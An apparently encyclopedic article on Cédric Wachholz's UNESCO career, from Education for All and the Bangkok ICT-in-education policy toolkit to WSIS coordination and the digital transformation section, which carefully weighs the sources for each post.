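# Cédric Wachholz: a career in digital policy and ICT in education at UNESCO

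## Who is Cédric Wachholz, and how did the UNESCO career begin?

Cédric Wachholz is an official of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), which is based in Paris. He joined in 1998 as a specialist in e-learning, the use of computers and the internet for teaching. He later moved from UNESCO's education department to its department for media, access to information and digital policy, where he came to head a section with several lines of work on artificial intelligence (AI). His title in 2024 was Chief of Section, Digital Innovation and Transformation Section, according to the speaker page in the Internet Governance Forum (IGF)'s *IGF 2024 Parliamentary Track* (2024). The IGF is the yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy.

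Wachholz's career is of interest mainly because he came to AI policy through schools and literacy programmes. The section came to it partly the same way. In October 2019, in *Cédric Wachholz*, a short note for the Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age, Bussemaker (2019) still gave the section's name as ICT (information and communication technologies) in Education, Science and Culture and said it "also" worked on AI.

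### The standard speaker biography

Nearly every date in Wachholz's career comes from a standard speaker biography that several conference organisers have printed. It starts from the present post and works back to 1998. The IGF copy and the copy on RegHorizon's undated page, *Cédric Wachholz*, agree on every post and every year, and differ in a doubled "the" and a couple of hyphens. They also share oddities, such as the end date "Feb. 19" for one post and the phrase "headed before" for a unit in the Education Sector. Matching dates on the two websites therefore don't independently confirm each other.

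Neither copy has a named author. Such texts usually come from the speaker or the speaker's office, so this one is probably reliable about which jobs Wachholz held. It is less reliable for exact years, because the text may have passed from one conference to the next without anyone checking them.

Other documents confirm parts of the biography. In a July 2019 evaluation, UNESCO listed Wachholz as chief of section and former chief of the executive office in the same department, which fits the biography's end date of February 2019. A brochure by two members of the Bangkok office's ICT team, Rennie and Wachholz (2003), in *Using ICTs to Upgrade the Quality and Reach of Education*, supports the account of the Bangkok years. The biography is the only source for 1998 to 2002.

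### UNESCO's staff and the place of a section chief

UNESCO's member states meet every two years in a General Conference to adopt the organisation's programme, which the Secretariat, the staff under the Director-General, carries out. The Secretariat is divided into large sectors, such as Education or Communication and Information (CI), each run by an Assistant Director-General (ADG). Sectors consist of divisions, and divisions consist of sections and units. For example, the 2019 evaluation lists one of Wachholz's colleagues in the Section for ICT in Education, Science and Culture, which was part of the CI Sector's Knowledge Societies Division. UNESCO also has field offices and regional bureaus outside Paris, including the Asia and Pacific Regional Bureau for Education in Bangkok.

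A chief of section thus works under a division director, an ADG and the Director-General, all of them bound by a programme that governments have voted. Their discretion lies mostly in how to carry it out. After the General Conference of autumn 2001, John Daniel, then ADG for Education, wrote in *Schools for 156 million children* (2001), an issue of UNESCO's education newsletter, that staff at headquarters, in the institutes and in the field were finishing their workplans for the next two years. A section can influence these workplans by proposing which training to run, what to publish and with whom to work. It cannot change the voted programme, and it does not control the budget and staff of its sector, which, according to the standard biography, the ADG manages with the help of an executive office.

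It is less clear how much money a chief can commit, or whom a chief can hire, without approval from above. Even so, UNESCO's hierarchy is reason enough not to assume that a programme was Wachholz's decision or idea just because it falls within his section.

### The posts since 1998

The table follows the order of the standard biography, turned round so that it begins with the earliest post.

| Dates | Post | Evidence apart from the biography |
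|---|---|---|
| 1998 to about 2000 (end date not given) | Education for All Division; job title not given | None |
| 2000–2002 | Focal point for ICT in education, Educational Policies and Strategies Division, Paris | None |
| 2002–2006 | Chief of the ICT in Education Unit, regional bureau, Bangkok | Rennie and Wachholz, for 2003 |
| 2006–2008 | Office of the ADG for Education | None |
| Start and end not known | Head of the ICT in Education Unit, Education Sector | None |
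| Start and end not known | Coordinator of UNESCO's follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) | None |
| January 2017 to February 2019 | Chief of the Executive Office, CI Sector | UNESCO, July 2019, for the post but not the dates |
| Start not known; in post by July 2019 and still in 2024 | Chief of section, CI Sector | UNESCO, July 2019; Bussemaker, October 2019 |

The largest gap in the record is between 2008 and January 2017. Wachholz held two posts during those more than eight years, but neither is dated. The one document from this period is a report on education by the Broadband Commission (2013), a body that UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union set up to promote internet access. Its acknowledgements list Wachholz among the UNESCO contributors, without job titles. The Assistant Directors-General for Education and for Communication and Information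 jointly led UNESCO's editorial team for the report, so the list does not show which of the two sectors he worked in at the time.

Wachholz's biographies in English, French and German list no degree, no university and no employer before 1998, and how he came to UNESCO is unknown. By contrast, the Council of Europe's biography of Fengchun Miao, chief of the ICT unit in UNESCO's Education Sector, includes Miao's earlier job as head of a national research centre for computer education in China.

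### Education for All, 1998–2000

Wachholz's first post was in what the biography calls the Education for All (EFA) Division. EFA was an international commitment to give every child and adult a basic education. It began in March 1990 at a world conference in Jomtien, Thailand, where 155 governments and 150 organisations set targets of getting all children into primary school and halving adult illiteracy by 2000. Those figures come from The Japan Times' *Education for all is an attainable goal* (2000). The EFA Forum kept the movement going between conferences. UNESCO hosted its secretariat, and according to Müller's history of the movement, its task was to support follow-up in each country and keep governments, aid agencies and non-governmental organisations in touch with one another.

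When Wachholz arrived, the deadline was two years away, and countries did not meet it. In April 2000, more than 1,000 representatives of governments, agencies and non-governmental organisations met in Dakar, Senegal, to review progress, and they moved the deadline to 2015. DVV International's *Taking stock of education for all one year after the Dakar* (2001) recorded that five UN agencies shared responsibility for the drive. They included UNESCO, the World Bank and the UN Population Fund.

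There is no record of what Wachholz did in this first job, and the division's name is uncertain. An issue of UNESCO's education newsletter from the end of 2001 mentions no EFA Division. A Basic Education Division published it, and the officials who spoke in it about EFA belonged to a Dakar Follow-up Unit. This is weak evidence against the biography, because Daniel wrote in the same issue that the Secretariat was going through a thorough reform, and a division that existed in 1998 could easily have been renamed by then. The name could also be an informal label for whichever office handled EFA. A document from 1998 or 1999 is needed to confirm it.

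### Technology and the post of focal point, 2000–2002

UNESCO was interested in computers for schools before Dakar. It held a first congress on education and informatics in Paris in 1989 and a second, on "Educational Policies and New Technologies", in Moscow in July 1996, according to THE Journal's *UNESCO's Mission in the Promotion of International Cooperation* (1997). Around 2000 the subject became more central to UNESCO's work because the organisation began to tie it to the EFA targets.

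The size of those targets helps to explain why. UNESCO reported in late 2001 that one in five school-age children in developing countries was not in school, and that 32 countries risked missing universal primary enrolment by 2015. Schools would need room for another 156 million children. Primary education alone would cost an extra $8 billion to $15 billion a year, while foreign aid, according to the same report, had averaged about $703 million in 1997 and 1998. Countries also had to train many new teachers and retrain many of the 60 million already working. Anything that might teach more people for less money, or reach villages without a trained teacher, was bound to attract attention.

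It was far from clear whether technology could do that. UNESCO's Division of Higher Education had commissioned a study of ten cases of distance learning for teachers in nine countries, and the results were mixed. Print was still the main medium. An online course in Chile cost about as much as the same course taught face to face. Brazil's television programme was expensive to develop, and its cost per student was low only because so many people took it. Radio in South Africa and Mongolia cost learners fairly little. On this evidence, the newest technology was not the obvious choice for the poorest countries.

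Daniel drew a similar lesson from an August 2001 meeting in Beijing, which he described in another issue of the newsletter, UNESCO (2001). Education ministers from nine countries with very large populations met to review their progress on EFA, and experts met alongside them to discuss distance education and new technologies for basic education. The experts reported good progress on equipment and internet access but, in Daniel's account, lacked a framework for evaluation, research and development that would help them learn which uses worked. He also worried that technology would give more choices to people who already had good schools without reaching those who had none.

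In September 2001, UNESCO's planning institute contributed the paper *New functions of higher education and ICT to achieve education for all* (Sanyal, 2001) to an expert roundtable in Paris on how universities and technology might support literacy and basic education. By early November, the General Conference had made the contribution of ICT to education, science and culture one of two cross-cutting themes of the 2002–2003 programme, alongside the eradication of poverty. Every project under these themes needed the support of at least three sectors.

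Wachholz held his second post in this setting, as focal point for ICT in education in the Educational Policies and Strategies Division. At the UN, a focal point is the person colleagues and outside partners contact about a given subject. The title does not normally imply a team, and the biography mentions none before Bangkok. It also lists no project or publication from these two years, so it would be wrong to credit Wachholz with the Beijing meeting or the new theme just because they fell within his subject during his time in the post.

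More is known about the division, which was working on national education plans that were to set out how each country would reach the EFA goals. A UNESCO survey in 2001 had found that most developing countries had weak planning systems. Gwang-Chol Chang, a member of the division, complained in UNESCO's *Education Today* (2002) that some plans were little more than statements of policy, with no budget and no account of how to carry them out. UNESCO responded by sending out mobile teams of experts, each covering two or three countries. A Norwegian grant of $600,000 paid for the teams, and sixteen countries were on the first list. Chang had also co-written a guide to planning education systems by computer simulation.

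UNESCO placed an ICT specialist among planners rather than with the staff who worked on teacher training or literacy, which suggests that it saw technology at least partly as a question of national policy about what a ministry should buy, for whom, and in what order. This is an inference from the organisation chart, but it is consistent with the earliest text that carries Wachholz's name. In that text, written in Bangkok a year after Wachholz left this post, Rennie and Wachholz traced their programme to the Dakar framework and the charter from the Group of Eight's 2000 Okinawa summit. They argued that technology could reach people whom schools had left out and raise the quality of teaching, but also said plainly that it would not achieve EFA by itself and that programmes without proper planning had often widened the gaps they were meant to close.

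Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Thailand were among the sixteen countries on the list for the mobile teams. In 2002 Wachholz moved to the same region to head the ICT unit at the Bangkok bureau.

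## What did Wachholz do at UNESCO's Bangkok office?

Japan paid for most of UNESCO Bangkok's work on ICT in education while Wachholz was there. On 24 October 2001, the Japanese government and UNESCO signed an agreement for a regional programme under the Japanese Funds-in-Trust (JFIT), through which Japan funds agreed UNESCO projects. Work began in May 2002, the year Wachholz arrived, and by early 2004 the programme had ten projects. Shinohara (2004), then manager of the bureau's ICT in Education Team, gave this history at a Bangkok workshop in *Welcoming Remarks at Opening Ceremony*.

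### How the ten projects fitted together

One project helped ministries to write a national policy on technology in education. Three others trained teachers. One of these was regional and aimed to reach up to 500 teacher trainers, who would then train their colleagues, and the other two were in Sri Lanka and Cambodia. A project called SchoolNet developed lessons in science, mathematics and languages to try in three secondary schools in each of eight South-East Asian countries. One project brought technology to community learning centres, which serve adults and young people outside the school system, and another worked with vocational colleges. The remaining three, which supported the others, were a survey of what countries were already doing, a set of indicators for measuring progress, and a clearing house that shared information and materials.

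These parts depended on one another. A policy was of little use if teachers could not carry it out, and trained teachers needed lessons in their own curriculum. The project in Cambodia tested the whole design by combining policy, teacher training, curriculum and non-formal education in one country.

The indicators were perhaps the most difficult part. In August 2002 the bureau brought 13 participants from eight countries to Manila to agree on a core set. According to UNESCO Bangkok's *Consultative Workshop on Performance Indicators for ICT in Education* (2003), earlier indicators mostly counted equipment and connections. They showed how far technology had spread but not whether pupils were learning to solve problems with it. Carmelita Villanueva, the keynote speaker, said that no country in the region had tried systematically to measure the effect on teaching and learning. The programme therefore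 began with the same lack of evidence that experts had reported to Daniel in Beijing a year earlier.

By June 2006 the bureau had released a CD-ROM of SchoolNet materials based on the curricula of eight countries, according to Digital Learning's *Bangkok* (2006). The teacher-training meetings led to draft regional guidelines in 2005. At the end of 2009 the bureau hired an author to update them, who found that technology had changed too much for a revision, according to the preface to UNESCO Bangkok's *ICT Transforming Education*.

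According to the standard biography, Wachholz led work in nearly all these areas, but documents from the time name him mainly in connection with the policy project and the two brochures that presented the programme.

### What the brochures argued

Luisa Rennie and Wachholz coordinated, edited and wrote both brochures, the first in 2003 and the second in 2004. *Harnessing Technologies towards Quality Education for All in Asia and the Pacific* (Wachholz and Rennie, 2004) repeated the first brochure's warning that technology was not enough by itself. Wachholz and Rennie thought programmes would fail if they had computers and bandwidth but no policy, no lasting support for teachers, no place in the curriculum and no close monitoring of results. In the first brochure, they had also written that many teachers saw technology as a threat to their authority, and that their pupils often knew more about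 computers than they did.

The foreword to the 2004 brochure criticizes countries more harshly, for wasting scarce money on hardware and on poor training and software. Sheldon Shaeffer, the bureau's director, signed the foreword, so it isn't safe to quote this as Wachholz's opinion. Wachholz probably agreed, though, because the bureau's ICT team made the same point about waste in a 2006 article for eGov that listed him as one of two contacts.

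The director's words are hard to separate from those of Wachholz and Rennie. The remark about bandwidth first appeared in Shaeffer's 2003 foreword, and they used it almost word for word in their own text the next year. Both brochures promoted a donor-funded programme, and they are better evidence of the office's position than of anyone's personal convictions. Still, it is notable that a brochure of this kind gave so much space to how such programmes fail.

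### The Meta-survey

The survey of existing practice, which UNESCO called the Meta-survey, was supposed to inform all the other projects. Its overview chapter was by Glen Farrell, a senior consultant at the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body for distance education. In *UNESCO Meta-survey on the Use of Technologies in Education*, Farrell (2003) collected examples from around the world as background to the chapters on Asia and the Pacific. He chose them to illustrate trends and warned that they were not a list of good practice. He also assumed that technology spreads among schools as it does in farming and medicine, from a few innovators to early adopters and then to everyone else, but admitted that he knew of no education research that supported this.

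Farrell found that places with poor infrastructure still relied mainly on radio, television and print, and he advised against dropping them for the internet. Several of his examples combined older media with newer technology. At Kothmale in Sri Lanka, a community radio station looked up information on English-language websites and explained it on air in Sinhalese and Tamil. In a Philippine project, science teachers requested a video by text message and received it by satellite on a recorder attached to the classroom television. That project had only begun in May 2003, so Farrell could not yet report what pupils learned from it.

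The survey also counted national policies, and *Needs Assessment of ICT in Education Policy Makers* (Gigling, 2004) reported the results. Twelve UNESCO member states in the region had no ICT policy at all. Another 11 were drafting one for education or had only a section on education or training in a general technology policy. The other 21 had a policy for ICT in education, though some of these were very poor. These figures showed a clear need for the policy project.

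Farrell's chapter does not show what part Wachholz had in the survey. Farrell thanked the Commonwealth of Learning and its staff and did not mention Wachholz, but one contributor's thanks are weak evidence of who commissioned or edited the whole volume.

### The policy project

In the March 2004 speech, Shinohara introduced Wachholz ("Cedric") as the project officer and left him to explain what the project had done so far. UNESCO had approved and funded it in January 2003. It started with a workshop for senior officials, which ran from 18 February to 31 May that year in four phases, two face to face in Bangkok and two online. About 50 people took part, including 25 from the education ministries of ten countries, among them several ministers and vice-ministers.

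The officials asked UNESCO for tools that would help them fit technology into their school systems. This request led to the policy-makers' toolkit, the project's main product. Wachholz and Rennie also reported that an external evaluation of the workshop had shown "impressive results". However, only 13 of the 25 policy makers answered the evaluators' questionnaire, and people who found a workshop useful are more likely to reply.

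#### What the ministries wanted

Before building the toolkit, the bureau hired Max Gigling, a consultant, to find out what its users needed. Gigling and a member of the ICT team held 14 interviews, each lasting 10 to 45 minutes, with officials from eight South-East Asian countries during a SchoolNet meeting in December 2003. Shaeffer also gave a questionnaire to education ministers from the Pacific islands. In an accompanying letter, he asked them to send late replies to "my colleague", Wachholz. Five countries answered in time.

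The officials said they had little trouble finding information. They most wanted to see the policies and experiences of countries like their own, anywhere in the world. One Philippine respondent dismissed an American study because the result might be the reverse in the Philippines. Several also doubted that technology improved education at all and asked for evidence. Gigling suggested that the two answers were compatible because technical information was easy to find but reliable evidence from the region was rare.

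The policy project put special emphasis on girls and women, but this was a lower priority for the ministries. In the workshop evaluation's questionnaire, gender came last among 16 topics officials wanted information about, and nobody raised it in the interviews. Gigling advised UNESCO to press the subject harder.

Gigling did not present the sample as representative and warned that officials might have described their countries in a flattering light. Gigling mainly recommended that the toolkit include sample policies that users could filter by features such as a country's size, population and infrastructure, but wanted it to discourage ministries from simply copying them.

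#### The date of the blueprint

Experts and policy makers then met on 2–4 March 2004 to agree on an outline for the toolkit. Wachholz and Rennie's brochure dates this workshop to March 2003, but that is almost certainly a misprint. Shinohara's opening speech carries the 2004 dates and describes the meeting as a follow-up to the events of February to April 2003. The ICT team also gave March 2004 in its eGov article. The earlier date is also unlikely because the officials who asked for the toolkit were still halfway through their own workshop in March 2003. Gigling's contract for work on the toolkit scheduled a meeting for 24–26 February 2004, so the workshop was probably postponed by a week.

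#### From three tools to a finished toolkit

UNESCO had first planned three tools. By mid-2004 there were seven:

- a short guide to the essentials for decision makers
- a toolbox for mapping a country's present situation
- a tool for identifying where in education technology might help
- a tool for formulating policy
- a toolbox for planning how to carry the policy out
- a tool for evaluating the results
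- a tool for designing a master plan to extend what worked

Much of the longer list covered what happens after a ministry adopts a policy, which is when programmes went wrong, according to the brochures. None of the seven was a separate collection of sample policies, although one of the tools may have contained some.

The toolkit was finished and used. Wachholz managed the project, but the Academy for Educational Development and a firm called Knowledge Enterprise developed the content. More than 150 people reviewed version 1.1 in March 2005, and two revised versions followed by July. In September, education planners from Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand tried out version 1.3 at the first training workshop, in Chiang Mai. The World Bank's infoDev programme, which dealt with technology and development, also joined the work. The second version had 19 tools in six toolboxes, according to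 The CI's *ICT in Education Toolkit Version 2*.

One example of the toolkit in use was a four-day workshop for Indian education officials in New Delhi in August 2007. Digital Learning's *The Online Education Toolkit for Policy Makers, Planners and Practitioners* described participants working through the toolboxes in order. They started with national goals and the state of education, chose priorities, planned equipment and staff training, looked at teaching materials, worked out costs and management, and finished with evaluation. UNESCO ran the workshop with the chipmaker Intel, whose representative used part of it to present a computer designed for giving one to every pupil. This fit poorly with the toolkit's advice that governments decide on their educational needs before choosing equipment. Wachholz had left Bangkok by then, and two of his former colleagues led the sessions.

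Michael Trucano, who worked on the toolkit at infoDev, later wrote about it in the World Bank's *Lessons from the drafting of national educational technology policies*. Over about a decade, more than thirty low- and middle-income countries used it to plan or review their policies. It is no longer in use because keeping an online toolkit up to date with the technology proved too difficult. Trucano observed that governments that set out to write a policy nearly always produce one, but that doing so does not necessarily benefit teachers and pupils. He also found that governments often started writing a policy because a large purchase of equipment was already on the way.

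The toolkit reached many ministries, a respectable result for a project that began with one workshop, but it is unknown how many countries spent their money better because of it. The Bangkok unit wanted all 45 member states in the region to have a national policy on ICT in education by 2008. By 2006, its activities had reached 24 of them.

### The Cambodian workshop of April 2004

Wachholz also advised Cambodia's government directly. Directors of several departments in its education ministry had formed a working group and drafted an ICT policy. On 8 April 2004 they shared the draft with a wider range of people at a workshop. Wachholz supported the workshop as an "ICT Policy expert" from Bangkok, and the organisers collected comments for revising the draft.

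The only account of this small workshop is in a brochure that Wachholz co-wrote, which does not record what he advised or which comments the ministry accepted. The workshop met a need that Cambodia had expressed a few months earlier, when its representative told Gigling's interviewers that the country would like to see a model policy from somewhere in a similar position.

Cambodia also had trained staff and equipment for the policy to cover. By spring 2004, over 250 Cambodian teacher trainers had each received 96 hours of ICT training, and the project had given teacher-training colleges 165 second-hand computers from Japan and Korea, enough for most colleges to fill a computer room. A bus with laptops, cameras and educational videos had visited 18 of the 24 provinces in about six months, and over 1,600 people had used it. These are the results of the whole Cambodian project, which UNESCO's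 Phnom Penh office helped to run, and should not be credited to Wachholz personally.

### Was Wachholz chief of the unit?

In March 2004, Shinohara introduced himself as manager of the ICT in Education Unit's team, Shaeffer as its coordinator and Wachholz as a project officer. Shinohara was still manager that July, when he gave the opening speech at a SchoolNet workshop (Shinohara, 2004, *Welcome Remarks at Opening Ceremony*). The standard biography says Wachholz was Chief of the unit from 2002 to 2006 and led a team of 15, which is therefore very unlikely to be right for the first half of that period.

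The 2004 brochure lists twelve team members in Bangkok and two in Phnom Penh, which is close to the biography's figure of 15. But the twelve include Shaeffer, who ran the bureau, and Shinohara, so Wachholz can't have been in charge of that group. He could have headed a smaller unit within it, but then "project officer" would be an odd way to introduce him to guests.

More likely, he was promoted after July 2004. In November 2005, Trucano (2005) thanked "Cedric Wachholz and the ICT in Education team at UNESCO-Bangkok" in *Knowledge Maps*, as one might thank the head of a team. In 2006 the bureau was using the name "ICT in Education Unit", and Wachholz was the first contact listed under the team's eGov article. Neither text gives him a title. He probably rose to lead the unit around 2005, and the biography probably applies his last Bangkok title to all four years. A staff list from 2005 or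 early 2006 could confirm this.

According to the biography, Wachholz left Bangkok in 2006 for the office of the Assistant Director-General for Education. That date looks right. ESCAP's *List of Participants* (2006) lists Fengchun Miao, then a programme specialist for ICT in education, as UNESCO's representative at a meeting in Bangkok on 1 December 2006, where UN agencies and regional bodies coordinated their ICT work.

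## How did the career move from education to wider digital policy?

Wachholz returned to Paris in 2006 as an education specialist, and by 2017 he was chief of the Executive Office of UNESCO's Communication and Information (CI) Sector. In between, he coordinated UNESCO's follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), in which e-learning was one of six subjects. He had probably started that work by May 2009.

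### The office of the ADG for Education and the headquarters unit

The Internet Governance Forum's copy of the standard biography gives no job title for Wachholz's time in the office of the ADG for Education (2006–2008), and nothing else is known about these two years. Staff in such an office usually help the head of the sector with plans, budgets and reports, so this may have been his first UNESCO post since 2000 that was not mainly about technology. But he may equally have advised the ADG on technology.

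Wachholz also headed the ICT in Education Unit at headquarters. In 2016, Miao's *UNESCO's Work in ICT in Education Policy* listed the unit's tasks as organising high-level policy debates, analysing trends and helping countries write policies and master plans. The unit still used the toolkit that began in Bangkok. By then UNESCO had held more than 30 national workshops and directly trained over 1,000 policy makers. These totals include years after Wachholz left the unit, so they are weak evidence about his own time there.

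The biography doesn't date this post but lists it between the ADG's office and the WSIS work, which suggests that Wachholz took over the unit in 2008. He can't have stayed long if he then moved straight to WSIS. *High Level Panel* (2009), a programme page of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), lists him as UNESCO's contact for a session on access to knowledge in Geneva on 18 May 2009 and gives a general WSIS mailbox at UNESCO as his address. Abdul Waheed Khan, then ADG for Communication and Information, moderated the session.

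This suggests that Wachholz already worked for Khan's sector, but he could also have been in the Education Sector and helped with a panel that the CI Sector ran, because the two sectors worked together on ICT in education. *ICT in education according to UNESCO*, a page of the Association for the Development of Education in Africa (ADEA), describes a joint platform on the subject for UNESCO's education, science and communication sectors. A UNESCO staff list from 2008 or 2009 would show which sector he worked for.

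### What the summit agreed

WSIS was a UN summit in two parts. In Geneva in 2003, governments adopted a declaration of principles and a plan of action for spreading the benefits of information technology. In Tunis in 2005, they added the Tunis Agenda, which created the IGF and confirmed that companies, engineers and civil society should take part in governing the internet alongside governments. None of these texts is a treaty, so the results depend largely on follow-up. *WSIS+10*, by the digital rights group Access Now, gives a short account of both parts of the summit.

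The Geneva plan divides this follow-up into eleven action lines, numbered C1 to C11. A UN agency oversees each one. For example, *WSIS Action Lines and Facilitators*, a table from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), lists ITU for infrastructure and security. Line C7, on practical uses of technology, has eight parts, such as e-government, e-business and e-agriculture, with different agencies in charge.

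UNESCO became an interim contact for several lines after a meeting in February 2006. It was approved as facilitator that October, at its first public consultations on them in Paris, according to *WSIS follow up at UNESCO* (2006), a report by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. UNESCO usually says that it leads six of the eleven lines, though strictly it leads four whole lines and two of the eight parts of C7. The table gives an example of its work on each in 2013, taken from its yearly report to the UN (UNESCO, 2013).

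| Action line | Example from 2013 |
|---|---|
| C3, access to information and knowledge | A model policy on technology for pupils with disabilities |
| C7, e-learning | Help with national policies on ICT in education in Jamaica, Kenya and Oman |
| C7, e-science | Physics training modules for science teachers, with the research centre CERN |
| C8, cultural and linguistic diversity | A world report on internet domain names in different scripts |
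| C9, media | Support for 63 media projects in 52 developing countries |
| C10, ethics of the information society | A study of the ethical problems that new technologies raise |

Only the second row is close to what Wachholz had done in Bangkok. Coordinating the whole list also required some knowledge of press freedom, domain names and the ethics of technology.

### What coordinating the follow-up involves

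UNESCO describes itself as coordinator, facilitator and implementer of the WSIS outcomes. As implementer, it runs programmes like those in the table through specialists in its various sectors. As facilitator, it brings together the outside groups that work on each of its action lines. As coordinator, it keeps the whole process going with ITU, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD.

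Facilitation mostly takes the form of meetings, which in the early years were scattered and not very well attended. In May 2008, 1,182 people had said they would come to that year's round in Geneva, but only 490 had collected a badge by the day before it ended (ITU, *Third Consultation Meeting of WSIS Action Line Facilitators*, 2008). According to the same report, facilitators should collect information from everyone working on a line, not just describe their own activities. Miriam Nisbet, a division director, spoke for UNESCO on most of its lines.

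The agencies agreed to fit the meetings into a single week in 2009. This became the first WSIS Forum, and it included the panel for which Wachholz was the contact. By 2013 each forum drew some 1,300 people from more than 100 countries. At the 2012 forum, UNESCO held a meeting for each of its six lines, according to its report on that year, UNESCO (2013). The e-learning meeting covered phones, tablets and digital textbooks, and the media meeting covered freedom of expression on social media.

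UNESCO's coordination work included writing an annual report for the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which follows progress on WSIS, and running an online community with about 3,400 members. In 2013 it also chaired a group of some 30 UN bodies that tried to get technology included in the next set of global development goals. Most of this work depended on material from education, science, culture and media staff. A coordinator would have had to ask these colleagues for contributions without being their boss.

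Official lists confirm only the last two years of Wachholz's time in this job. UNCTAD (2015) lists him as "WSIS Coordinator" in UNESCO's delegation to the commission in May 2015. A year later, UNCTAD (2016) lists him as a programme specialist in the CI Sector's Knowledge Societies Division. ITU's *Moderated High-Level Policy Sessions*, the programme of that month's WSIS Forum, combines the two titles, so "WSIS Coordinator" was probably a task he had as a programme specialist rather than a separate rank.

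At the 2016 forum, Wachholz was the action line facilitator in two sessions with ministers and other senior officials. One was on knowledge societies, capacity building and e-learning, which included his old subject of ICT in education. The other went beyond that subject and covered access to information and knowledge. There is no record of what he said in either session.

It is less certain who coordinated the work between 2009 and 2015. Indrajit Banerjee spoke for UNESCO at the 2010 facilitators' meeting (ITU, 2010). He was then chief of the CI Sector's Section for ICT in Education, Science and Culture, which Wachholz headed in 2019. Wachholz could already have been coordinator in 2010, since a section chief would normally speak rather than a programme specialist. He may well have coordinated WSIS from 2009 until the end of 2016, but a single contact listing is weak evidence for the starting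 date.

### The ten-year review in Paris

UNESCO hosted the first meeting of the summit's ten-year review at its Paris headquarters on 25–27 February 2013, with ITU, UNDP and UNCTAD as partners. UN agencies had planned the review in three steps: the Paris meeting, an ITU meeting in 2014 and a UN General Assembly meeting in 2015. In *WSIS+10 review event at UNESCO*, Jānis Kārkliņš (2013), then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, counted more than 1,400 participants, 130 countries and 83 sessions, with another 800 people following online. UNESCO later put the attendance at 1,450.

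Companies and civil society helped to write the final statement in an open drafting group that participants could join, and the meeting adopted it by consensus. The statement called for universal access to information and the inclusion of women, people with disabilities and indigenous peoples, and it stressed freedom of expression and privacy. UNESCO's General Conference, which represents the governments of 195 member states, endorsed it in November 2013.

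Kārkliņš drew several conclusions for the UN commission that June: people should have the same freedom of expression online as offline, the ethics of new technologies needed more study, and the "multi-stakeholder" process, in which governments, companies and civil society work together, had proved efficient. The last is the most doubtful. Musiani called the meeting a "self-praising feast of multi-stakeholderism" in the title of an Internet Policy Review article, *WSIS+10*, and argued that the arrangements were still experimental ten years after Geneva and needed a realistic assessment. The criticism seems fair, because good attendance and an agreed text don't show that outside groups changed any decision.

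It is unknown what Wachholz did for the meeting, beyond contributing to the Broadband Commission's report on education, which UNESCO presented there.

### The WSIS+10 publication

Wachholz's clearest personal credit from these years is as one of four people who edited and coordinated the contributions to *Building Inclusive Knowledge Societies*, UNESCO's review of its work on WSIS since the summit. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported that the publication came out in early 2014, during the preparatory meetings for ITU's part of the WSIS review.

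A "knowledge society", in the publication's sense, is one whose people can turn information into knowledge that improves their lives. UNESCO preferred this term to "information society" because connections alone don't give people the skills to use what they find. The brochures Wachholz had co-written in Bangkok made much the same point about computers in schools. UNESCO had promoted the idea at WSIS from the start, so he didn't introduce it there.

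A 2011 study by UNESCO, the Internet Society and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that better networks and affordable prices encourage people to produce material in their own languages. That material gives others a reason to go online, which increases demand for the network. The lesson for governments was to plan for networks, prices and local content together. The Bangkok toolkit gave education ministries similar advice about equipment, training and lessons.

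The publication is more useful as a catalogue of UNESCO's activities than as an evaluation. UNESCO was reviewing its own work, and it calls its 2005 world report "influential" and an important contribution to the summit. The publication describes many projects, such as community radio stations with internet access in Mali, Mozambique and Senegal, but includes much less about how they changed people's lives. UNESCO does admit that access was still limited for many people in poor countries.

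ITU listed the publication among the background documents for its 2014 meeting. ITU's *WSIS+10 High-Level Event* reports that the organisers handled more than 500 written contributions, so it is hard to know how much influence this one had. It is also unclear which parts Wachholz edited. The credit shows that he helped to assemble an account of work across UNESCO, which fits the biography's description of the coordinator's job.

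### Chief of the Executive Office, 2017–2019

According to the biography, Wachholz became Chief of the Executive Office of the CI Sector in January 2017. The UN commission's lists fit this date, since he was in UNESCO's delegation in 2015 and 2016 but is missing from the lists in UNCTAD (2017) and UNCTAD (2018). This is weak evidence, because delegations changed a lot from year to year. In 2013, for example, the ADG represented UNESCO alone.

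UNESCO's *Chief of Executive Office (Communication and Information)* (2023), an advertisement for the same post six years later, describes its duties. The chief supervises the sector's contributions to UNESCO's medium-term strategy and to its programme and budget. Once member states have approved the programme, the chief oversees the workplans, checks how divisions carry them out and makes sure the reports to governments are good enough. The chief also advises the ADG on where to put money and staff, and helps field offices solve problems with their projects.

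Working in an executive office is quite different from running a programme. With the 63 media projects supported in 2013, for example, programme staff would deal with the projects and the people carrying them out. An executive office would consider whether the work matched the voted programme, whether the money was being spent on time and what the sector should report about it. Its chief sees the whole sector's budget and can influence many decisions, but the ADG makes them.

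The biography describes the job in nearly the same words as the vacancy notice. It says that Wachholz provided "strategic decision-making support" to the ADG on the sector's activities, budget and staff, and the notice lists "strategic advice and decision-making support" on almost the same subjects. The biography's wording probably comes from an earlier job description, so it is good evidence of what the post was for, but not of what Wachholz achieved in it. No decision from these two years is publicly linked to him.

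The 2023 notice listed the post at grade P-5, a senior professional grade just below director, so the move from programme specialist was probably a promotion. The notice required an advanced university degree. If UNESCO also required one in 2016 or 2017, Wachholz probably has one, though his biographies don't mention it. He left the Executive Office in February 2019 and returned to programme work as a chief of section in the same sector.

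## What has Wachholz done as head of UNESCO's digital transformation section?

In 2019 Wachholz's section still dealt mainly with technology in education, science and culture. By December 2024, when he talked to members of parliament in Riyadh about how to regulate AI, the section had changed its name at least once and its staff were training civil servants and judges. It is often hard to tell how much of this work was Wachholz's own.

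### The section's names

In October 2019 the section was still called ICT in Education, Science and Culture. Its next name was probably Digital Innovation and Transformation Section, which appears on RegHorizon's undated page about Wachholz and on the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) speaker page for December 2024. But the moderator in Riyadh on 17 December 2024 introduced him as chief of the "Section for Digital Policy and Digital Transformation", according to the official captions, IGF's *Building parliamentary capacity to effectively shape the digital realm* (2024).

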